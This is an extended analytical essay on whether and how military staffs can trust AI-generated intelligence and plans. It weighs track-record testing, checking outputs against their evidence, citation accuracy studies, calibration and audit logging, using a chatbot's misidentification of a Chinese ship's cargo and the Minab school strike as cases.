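*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides a more recent measurement that fits the example better. It reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies when they judged pairs of answers, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, that correlation would mean the second is wrong in about 48% of the cases where the first is wrong. The example's 60% is therefore somewhat pessimistic. Models that read images matter more in targeting, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 such models together carried the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

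Polling several models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. By contrast, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with AI-written software in which a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The same paper also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the gain expected if their errors had been independent.

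Supporters of the gates can reply that a staff could measure the overlap and choose models that err differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives them some support, finding that across 62 tasks the deviations of most leading models were strongly correlated, but those of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. Independence seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the model version, so a staff would have to measure it on its own kind of problem. This would require problems with known answers, which the staff could also use to test each model directly.

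### Why a record can justify belief

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the philosophical argument for relying on such tests. The paper is about computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. Its theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces true results most of the time. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, the drinker can expect that the next one will probably be good too, without knowing how the machine works.

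Durán and Formanek hold that users need reasons to believe a machine is reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons: tests of the software and its results, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider rather weak by itself. Hill and Blair's consensus gate uses only one of these, and less fully than scientists do.

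Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that closely agreed on when infections would peak. One put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher than the other. Because the researchers knew how both simulations worked, they could trace this difference to the first one's simpler assumption about how people mix. A staff comparing closed language models would see where the models disagreed but could not trace the cause this way.

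The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that one grave error can destroy the case for trusting a system even if it barely changes its average performance. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5's different flight path, a velocity reading grew too large for the space the software set aside for it.

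Durán replies that users should first run the system again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and the grounds for calling the system reliable were inadequate, mistaken or incomplete. For instance, a face-recognition system tested on uncovered faces has no record on people in masks. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a commander because it explains after a failure why the record did not apply. A staff taking a model from exercises into a war may not know beforehand which differences matter.

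Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that both the machine and its user are part of the process that must be reliable. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice will take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in another. They also argue that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes.

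Since most users cannot test a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Certifiers would need a description of the main design choices, the problems developers foresee and what they have done about them. Trust based on performance therefore still requires transparency, but more of it goes to certifiers than to commanders.

### How many trials a record needs

If a system's true error rate were 1%, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. So 299 error-free trials show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. Showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If one error occurs, showing that the rate is under 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

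Officials credited Maven with helping to find 2,000 targets in four days. At that scale, an error rate of 1% would mean 20 wrong targets, and a rate of 0.1% would mean two.

For trials to be independent, each should be a fresh case from the conditions in which the system will be used, so 300 variations on one river crossing would count for far fewer than 300 trials. The results also apply only to the version tested, so a new model needs new trials. To complete 3,000 trials within the Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new models into use, testers would have to run 100 a day. That is feasible for labelled photographs of vehicles, because a computer can mark the answers, but hardly realistic for courses of action that experienced officers have to read and judge.

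### Choosing a model and getting to know it

*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) proposes a way to choose among models using existing test results. Perry, an Air Force officer, treats a model like a junior lieutenant, whom superiors judge by character, competence and control. Perry lists tests under these headings and gives each test a weight. Factual knowledge and accuracy under misleading prompts get weights of up to 1.5. Avoiding invented facts gets 1.4, and privacy gets only 0.8, partly because classified networks already protect the data.

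Perry also argues against demanding explanations during a fight, partly because human officers cannot fully explain their decisions either. Stopping to question a model could be fatal, so Perry would reserve most transparency for training, testing and post-mission review.

The scheme has numerical weights, but Perry compares the models by judgement instead of multiplying the test scores by the weights, because the tests use scales that are hard to combine. Adding up the weighted rows of Perry's comparison would also have given privacy more influence than the two most important tests combined. Privacy has six rows with a total weight of 4.8, while only two rows have the top weight of 1.5, for a total of 3.0. The data come from a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were well out of date by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. Transparency and accountability have weights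 of 1.3 each but no scores, because Perry found no suitable test for either.

Benchmarks can show a buyer which model does better on average, but an officer also needs to sense when a particular model is about to fail. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that this sense comes from familiarity. Military dogs are opaque and sometimes disobey, yet handlers trust them after training together. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist understands animal behavior far better.

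Wood wants soldiers to become handlers of AI systems in the same sense. They would take part in the system's training, try to trick or break it, accompany it on operations and help diagnose its failures. The handler would decide when it is safe to let the system act and would be responsible for what it does. Perry would instead hold a model's creators responsible until governments settle the policy.

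The proposal is mainly about autonomous systems, and Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Unlike dogs, networked systems can all make the same mistake at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine; one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Companies train language models before any officer sees them, and a staff that has learned one model's habits may soon have to work with another. Officers could still spend time trying to break each new model. They would also need to check their instincts, since Wood concedes that people who know their pets well do not always predict their behavior well. A simple check would be to have handlers guess which test cases a model will get wrong and count how often they are right.

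### Judgements that nobody can score

Pfaff (2026), of the Army War College, objects in *From Reliability to Fit* that many military questions have no correct answer to test a model against. When a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check, and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. A forecast of what an enemy commander intends may remain in dispute even after the event. A plan's outcome may not show whether it was sound, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have right answers that more data and computing power can often bring closer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer.

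For mysteries, Pfaff would judge "cognitive fit", his term for how well the whole arrangement of people, models and tools suits its situation. In every planning cycle, the staff would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly and produces plausible explanations, and whether feedback is improving its decisions. Pfaff compares this to predators, which only need to catch enough prey to survive.

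This is a sensible description of a staff that learns, but it sets no threshold, so a staff could believe that it fits its environment well until something goes badly wrong. The comparison with predators is also uncomfortable in targeting, because it considers only the predator's survival, and a mistaken strike has victims. Asking officers whether an explanation is plausible also raises Hill and Blair's worry again that a plausible explanation may be false.

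Those who would base trust on a model's track record can answer much of Pfaff's objection by checking parts of its output separately. A course of action contains many claims that people can check, such as where an enemy battalion is or how much fuel a convoy needs. Forecasts can be scored too, if they name an event, a date and a probability. For example, people can check a forecast that an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday, even though they may never learn what its commander intended. If a model gives many such events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. The record has to be long because a single forecast is almost no evidence of whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

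Supporters of this view can add that armies have the same difficulty with people. Nobody can properly score a general's reading of the enemy, yet armies promote generals partly on their records. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about the model. If a model's judgement is unlike anything in the tests and nobody can check any part of it, good scores on other tasks give a commander little reason to trust it.

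A good record can also make people less careful. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) describes how people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent and rely on it too much. Pfaff cites later work by Zerilli and others for the stronger claim that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because systems that often fail keep people alert.

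A more reliable system can let fewer errors through even if the officers using it are less alert. Suppose one system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and alert officers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Another errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and bored officers catch none, so 10 get through. Officers using the first system would have to catch more than 90 of its errors to let fewer through. The more reliable system could still be worse if its errors were much graver, or if conditions changed and it began to fail more often while nobody was paying attention.

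A headquarters could measure how attentive its officers are by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The headquarters would then have a test record of how reliable the officers and the model are together, which is the kind of reliability that Schmidt and Blatt say matters.

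## The view that outputs should be checkable against their evidence

A test record shows how often a model is wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong. Supporters of a middle position therefore want someone on the staff to be able to check each important claim against its evidence. If the evidence supports the claim, the commander can act on it without knowing how the model computed it.

### Why a checkable answer needs no account of its origin

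*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper's example, someone asks a program whether there is a way through a maze, and it answers "yes." Without an explanation, that person must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

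This check works regardless of how the program found the route. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation may misreport how a system reached its answer, as long as a person can still use it to test the answer. A complete printout of a large model's weights would be accurate but useless for checking anything. Fok and Weld do accept, though, that accurate accounts of how a system works may help people learn its abilities over time.

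Even a poor adviser can be useful if its advice is easy to check. In another example from the paper, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy gets advice from a system that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the advice is right, they can accept it in those 10% of cases and correctly classify 80% of the remaining 90% themselves, for a total accuracy of 82%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone. None of the other 24 showed a gain of this kind that clearly came from the explanation. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks were also civilian ones, such as predicting income or repeat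 offending.

Checking outputs against their evidence has two limits. A citation that does not support a claim leaves the claim unproven, but the claim may still be true. The person checking must also be able to understand the evidence, so a link to a cargo list is of little use to an officer who cannot read one.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the error came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed sources, and other outlets have repeated it without adding sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

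Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii first provided intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command then asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express writes that the analyst supplied this mixture. If so, the analyst had all the evidence. If the system retrieved some of it, the analyst may never have seen some of the evidence behind the answer. In either case, the analyst could have compared the chatbot's statement with the manifest. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

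The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings about the cargo into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the document as "formatted like any other". The report is not public and may have listed some sources, but it evidently did not make the chatbot's role obvious, because officials discovered it only when they looked more closely.

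Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* cites two of the sources as saying that armed personnel were by then preparing to board the ship, and two others as saying that aircraft were already in the air. According to the Indian Express, more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and caught the mistake, after which officials called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

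A provenance mark is a label that stays attached to a statement and records where it came from. In this case, the mark belonged on the statement about the cargo from the moment the chatbot produced it. It would have shown that a chatbot had inferred the identification from the manifest and intercepted signals, and that no person had confirmed it. It could also have linked to the relevant line of the manifest. The mark alone would not have shown that the inference was wrong, but it would have given every later reader a reason to open the manifest and a quick way to do so. Officials found the error when the operation was about to begin, so the necessary evidence was evidently available, even if the manifest may have been too vague to settle the matter by itself.

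A human analyst could have misread the manifest too, and a mark reading "analyst's inference" would have been just as useful.

The mark would also have had to survive the second use of AI. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how research agents, models that search and write reports, revise their work when asked. After requests to change the format, 21% of one set of reports contained no cited web addresses. A safer design would store the marks outside the text, where a model rewriting the report cannot drop them.

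American officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staffs must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. The senators wrote that standards should ensure that no intelligence report sent out "contains AI-generated errors". No procedure can guarantee that, but a rule naming the kinds of claim that need a check, and who must do it, would be easier to follow and enforce.

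### Citations that lead to a passage

The most common way to make an answer checkable is retrieval. Before the model answers, software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model then cites those passages in its answer. Some tools point to the exact characters in the source, so a reader can compare the claim with a sentence instead of searching a 40-page file.

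Citations often fail in a way that is hard to notice, because the source exists and is about the right subject but does not support the claim. Researchers have measured how often this happens. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two sets of tests, DRBench and DRACO. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined answers to biomedical questions.

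| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRBench (2025) | 100 research tasks at PhD level | 78% to 94% of citations accurate, depending on the system |
| DRACO (2026) | 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity | Best system scored 65% for citation quality |
| Onweller and colleagues | 130 research questions | Sources supported 39% to 77% of cited claims, for leading companies' models |
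| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers and trials | 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, 15.9% did not |

The results vary partly because some tests are stricter than others. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. They also apply each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover. In *OpenBioRQ*, using a different model as judge lowered the share of citations rated unsupportive from 15.9% to 10.6%. All four tests used civilian questions, and newer models may do better, so these percentages may not apply to the system a military staff uses.

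The tests show that a working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. Of the links that Onweller and colleagues tested from the leading companies' models, over 94% worked and over 80% led to material on the right subject. A reader who only checks that the page is relevant learns very little about whether the claim is true, and still has to find the passage and compare it with the claim.

More searching can leave a model's claims less well supported. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models mixed up facts as the material grew. It is hard to say how general this is from only two models, but an officer who asks for the most thorough answer may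 get one that is less well supported.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin. They studied three systems in which several agents pass text to one another, so that one condenses search results, another writes notes and another assembles the report. The researchers compare this to a game of telephone. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

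- The text has no support in what the agent received.
- The agent relied on material that already lacked a citation.
- The agent had a cited source but left the citation out.
- The agent kept some of the citations it needed but not all.

Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62%. These rates are approximate, because the automated judge gave exactly the same verdict as human annotators on only 76% of the sentences in a small check. The chatbot in the ship incident was doing the harder kind of task, because it drew one conclusion from several sources.

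Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes. They told the agent that assembled the report to avoid uncited information, and they gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%, a modest gain from changes that are easy to make.

The support for a claim may also be somewhere other than where a reader would look. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation directly after a claim was the most common place to find its support, but accounted for only 30% to 46% of cases. Other claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited. Claims with no support in any of these places were less factual on average. Failing to find support is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, but it does not prove the claim false.

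### Marking inference and showing contrary evidence

A citation covers only statements that a source makes. An intelligence report also contains conclusions that no source states, and a system can mark these separately. Since the ship's real cargo is unknown, the following example is invented:

| Statement | Mark |
|---|---|
| The manifest lists 40 high-strength metal tubes. | Source, with a link to the line |
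| The tubes are for a nuclear weapons programme. | Inference |
| The manifest is genuine and complete. | Assumption |

A commander who reads the table can see that the alarming statement is the one without a source.

Marking each statement as sourced or inferred fails if the model writes the marks itself and labels an inference as sourced. Software can catch some of these errors by testing whether quoted words appear in the document, but testing automatically whether an inference is sound is much harder. Marks can also lose their effect if nearly every sentence has the same one.

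Models do not reliably provide this information unprompted. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model answers in scenarios that included deciding whether to engage an enemy ship or retreat. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 2.43 for making their assumptions, sources or reasoning visible, but between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and how easy they were to act on. The scores are rough because the raters agreed poorly, especially on how visible the basis for an answer was. They are still consistent with the concern that an answer can seem ready to use when a reader cannot see what it is based on.

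A system can also search for evidence against its own claim and show the results next to the claim. Fok and Weld describe a stronger version, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any, so that the person has to stay involved in the decision.

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, suggests why checking outputs against their evidence could matter. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame people for the more than 150 deaths. Whichever account is right, evidence against a target is useful only if it reaches the person who approves the target.

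If the screen shows no contrary evidence, a busy officer may take this as a good sign even when the search missed something. A system that always finds an objection is no better, because its objections don't help the officer tell strong plans from weak ones. COA-GPT's overview, which calls every plan feasible, has the same problem.

Showing alternative courses of action can similarly help a commander check a plan. Fok and Weld imagine asking a program which of a maze's three exits is nearest. If the program draws a route to one exit, a person can confirm that the route is open, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve this, though they have not tested it. A commander shown only one plan may likewise be able to confirm that it is feasible, but not that it is the best choice.

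The comparison fails because a battlefield allows far more than three possible plans. A model might offer two weak alternatives to its top-ranked plan, and a commander could then confirm only that the top plan is the best of the three. The commander's staff could reduce this risk by writing one of the alternatives before seeing the model's.

### Stated probabilities

A model can also give a probability for each claim. Confidence calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be right. To measure it, testers group claims by stated probability and count the right ones. Suppose they do this for 200 claims:

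| Stated probability | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All (average 79%) | 200 | 140 | 70% |

This model is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. The gap is widest at 95%, where a commander would be most inclined to skip the check. The probabilities are still useful because claims with higher probabilities are right more often. Staff who knew this table could read "95%" as about 80%.

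Such a table needs many cases to be reliable. A perfectly calibrated model that made only ten claims at 95% confidence would get eight or fewer right about 9% of the time.

A model can also be well calibrated and still have poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense. If it is right 70% of the time and writes "70%" next to every claim, the figures do not help a reader decide which claims to check. The wording of the claim also matters, because a hurried reader who sees "95% likely that the manifest lists metal tubes" may carry that confidence over to the very different claim that the tubes are for a weapons programme.

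### When a check pays for itself

A staff cannot check every claim, so it needs a way to decide which ones to check. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong and *d* the share of wrong claims that a check catches. Let *C* be the loss from acting on a wrong claim and *c* the loss from making one check.

Suppose *p* is 5% and *d* is 60%. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are wrong, and checking them all catches 30. That saves 30 × *C* and costs 1,000 × *c*, so checking pays if an error costs more than 33 times as much as a check. In general, checking pays when

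*p* × *d* × *C* > *c*

If a check takes an analyst 20 minutes, it is worthwhile only if the error would do more harm than the loss of about 11 hours of work. A wrong date in a routine summary might not do that much harm, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would do so much more that the exact values of *p* and *d* hardly matter.

For ordinary claims the values matter a great deal. The table gives the number of times more an error must cost than a check:

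| | Check catches 60% of errors | Check catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of claims wrong | 33 | 200 |
| 20% of claims wrong | 8 | 50 |

Poor calibration distorts this decision. In the earlier example, the model was wrong in 20% of the cases where it stated 95% confidence. A staff that took the 95% literally would check an output only if the harm from an error was at least 33 times the burden of checking, when eight times would be enough. It would therefore skip many worthwhile checks.

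People who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, according to research at the Wharton business school cited by Defense One. Careless checks catch fewer errors, and if the share they catch falls from 60% to 10%, many are no longer worth the time. The better remedy is usually to make checks more effective, for instance by linking to the exact passage that supports a claim, which also makes them quicker.

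The formula leaves out correct claims that people reject because of a check. If this happens to 5% of correct claims, and each rejection does a fifth as much harm as acting on a wrong claim, the threshold rises from 33 to about 49. The formula also treats all claims alike, although most decisions depend on only a few. The ship report may have contained dozens of statements, but the operation depended on the identification of the cargo, and a staff that checked only that would have gained most of the benefit of checking.

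### Time, secrecy and plans without sources

Lack of time is the most common objection to checking. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 targets from Maven's first four days in the Iran war would take about 667 hours. That would require about seven people on duty at all times over the four days, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters that plans a campaign in advance can staff that. A unit under fire may not have 20 minutes, and the enemy can act while the unit is checking.

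A shortage of skilled people may limit the checking of outputs more than a shortage of time. According to The Decoder, the former general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Ynetnews reports that veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it.

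Secrecy causes a different problem, because a link to an intercepted message is useless to an officer who is not allowed to open it. Someone with access can check the message and add their name and the date to the mark, which would also help investigators later. The officer then relies on a colleague's word, as officers often do with secret intelligence. This works only if the colleague opened the source, and it is safer if someone other than the person who ran the query confirms the result.

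Even a perfect check shows only that a claim matches its source. The senators' letter cites public reports that the targeting platform used in the Minab strike relied on outdated geographical data. If those reports are right, a cited record could have fully supported the target and still been wrong. A provenance mark should therefore include the date of the underlying observation. The unit list in COA-GPT had no field for this date.

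Plans are the hardest case for this view too. A staff can check the facts in a plan, but no document shows that the enemy will retreat, or that an attack at dawn will kill fewer people than one at night. Fok and Weld expect little help from explanations in such cases, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the system can observe. A commander choosing between two feasible plans can check what each assumes about the enemy, but still has to judge which assumption is more likely to be true.

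## The view that a full record for later audit matters most

Supporters of audit accept that a commander who must rely on one assumption about the enemy may never fully understand the plan built on it. They want armed forces to keep a record complete enough for others to reconstruct later how a model produced its output and what the staff did with it. Commanders could then trust a system partly because someone will find its errors and correct their causes.

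The record supports accountability, because investigators cannot fairly blame or clear an officer unless they know whether the officer ignored a warning or never received one. A force can also learn from the record, much as investigators use a crashed aircraft's flight recorder to find faults that other aircraft share, even though it cannot help the crew that crashed.

Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified at the September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Oliverio reported that Chapa raised the problem of auditing AI-assisted decisions afterwards and warned that small changes in an input can shift a model's output. If a few words can change the output, investigators need a record of the exact input rather than a rough one.

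*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Without a record of individual decisions, officials can answer only by describing the procedure staff were supposed to follow.

### What the record has to contain

The data sources and design documents that the American "traceable" principle covers describe a system in general. To reconstruct one decision, investigators need more:

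| Item | What investigators can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system answered, and whether its test record applies |
| System instructions (the developers' standing orders to the model) | Whether the developers steered the answer, for example by requiring every plan to be called feasible |
| Full input, word for word | Whether the question was leading or left out a known fact |
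| Retrieved documents as they stood | Whether the evidence was wrong or out of date |
| All outputs, including discarded ones | Whether the staff kept asking until they got an answer they liked |
| Tool calls (the model's requests to other software, such as a database search) | Where the model searched and what came back |
| Human edits | Whether a person or the model introduced an error |
| Time spent on review | Whether anyone could have read the file |
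| Approval | Who decided, and which version they had in front of them |

The system has to keep copies of the documents the model received, rather than links to them. Staff may correct a database entry the day after a mistake, and a link would then lead investigators to the corrected entry.

Review time is useful mainly when it is too short for anyone to have read the file, such as two seconds for 30 pages. A review time of an hour doesn't prove that the officer read it, because the file may have been open on the screen while the officer did something else.

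Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping the text. Maven reportedly processes 6 million pages a day. At 3,000 characters a page, that comes to about 18 gigabytes a day, or 6.6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Images and video take far more space, but a system can store each file once and refer to it in every log entry that needs it.

The log also needs protection against later changes. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) mentions audit trails based on blockchain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the text of the entry before it. If anyone alters that text, the code no longer matches, so tampering is easy to detect. But blockchain doesn't stop anyone from entering false information.

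Somebody must also decide which conversations to keep. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep records of AI use and its results if they rely on them in decisions or official business. But the Archives leaves each agency to judge when a use goes beyond personal convenience, which is hard to do at the time of use. When the analyst in the Chinese ship incident first asked a chatbot about the cargo, the question may have looked like a convenience. It became important only when the answer went into an intelligence report. Keeping everything for a fixed period and sorting it afterwards would be safer.

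In an October letter to President Trump, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the rules for keeping AI inputs and outputs, the contracts with suppliers, and past incidents, FedScoop reports. Their main concern was Trump's own reported use of the chatbot Grok, including a question about how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property, covers the prompts and the answers. They also cited the ship and the school in Minab as examples of AI misuse. For the school, that claim goes further than the public evidence. Elsewhere in the letter, they argue more cautiously that if a chatbot's faulty advice led to the deaths, Americans have a right to know.

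### Why running the prompt again may give a different answer

Investigators need the model's stored output to know what the analyst read. Asking the model the same question again may produce a different answer, because the wording depends partly on chance. If a model misidentifies a cargo in 5% of runs, an investigator who repeats the question 20 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing the mistake, and needs 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't make it.

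Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the program to always choose the most probable piece of text, or by fixing the seed, the number from which it generates its random choices. Small differences may remain because computers round the numbers they add, so the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds down each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001.

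A busy server may vary how it groups users' requests, which can change the order of such sums. The effect is usually far too small to matter, but it can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and that may change the rest of the answer. If each of the 500 pieces in an answer had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, the whole answer would match only 61% of the time. Engineers can largely prevent this as well by using identical hardware and software that keeps the order of the sums constant, though the model may run more slowly.

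Fixed settings make an answer repeatable but no more likely to be right. A model that misreads a manifest under fixed settings will misread it the same way each time. The model also remains sensitive to wording, as Chapa described, so an analyst who phrases the question slightly differently may still get another answer. Investigators have to try many wordings to learn whether an error came from one particular wording or from a general weakness.

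A supplier's update can make it impossible to repeat a query on the same system. Companies often keep a product's name while changing the weights, standing instructions or filters behind it, so a log entry that gives only the name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" does not identify which version answered. Customers of closed models do not normally hold the weights, so the old version may be gone before an inquiry starts unless the contract obliges the supplier to preserve it. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models makes this more likely. By October 2026, repeating a query that Claude had answered in February might have required help from Anthropic, which the Pentagon had replaced and was fighting in court.

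### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* reports the Iranian authorities' count of 175 or more.

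*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the causes. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show it walled off by 2017, with brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

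The Decoder adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and that its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times without correcting its entry.

Other checks were weak or missing. The Los Angeles Times reports that, with Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours. The civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had been cut from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target.

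Investigators need to see the evidence itself because a description can leave the cause of an error unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the image was older than reported, or it covered the wrong area or lacked detail, or reviewers missed what it showed. A stored copy would probably settle the matter in minutes and help establish whether the fault lay with the archive or with the people who looked at the image.

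### Whether a language model played a part

Reports disagree on this. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In Albergotti's report, the sources who blamed people said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list for years. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

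The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as American forces hit. Officials told Bloomberg in September that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. "AI" here could mean the language model, the image-recognition software or the way the system ranks targets.

These accounts may be more compatible than they look. A model could have summarised the old database entry or moved it up a list without being responsible for the entry itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. An AI system could still have played a smaller part in the strike.

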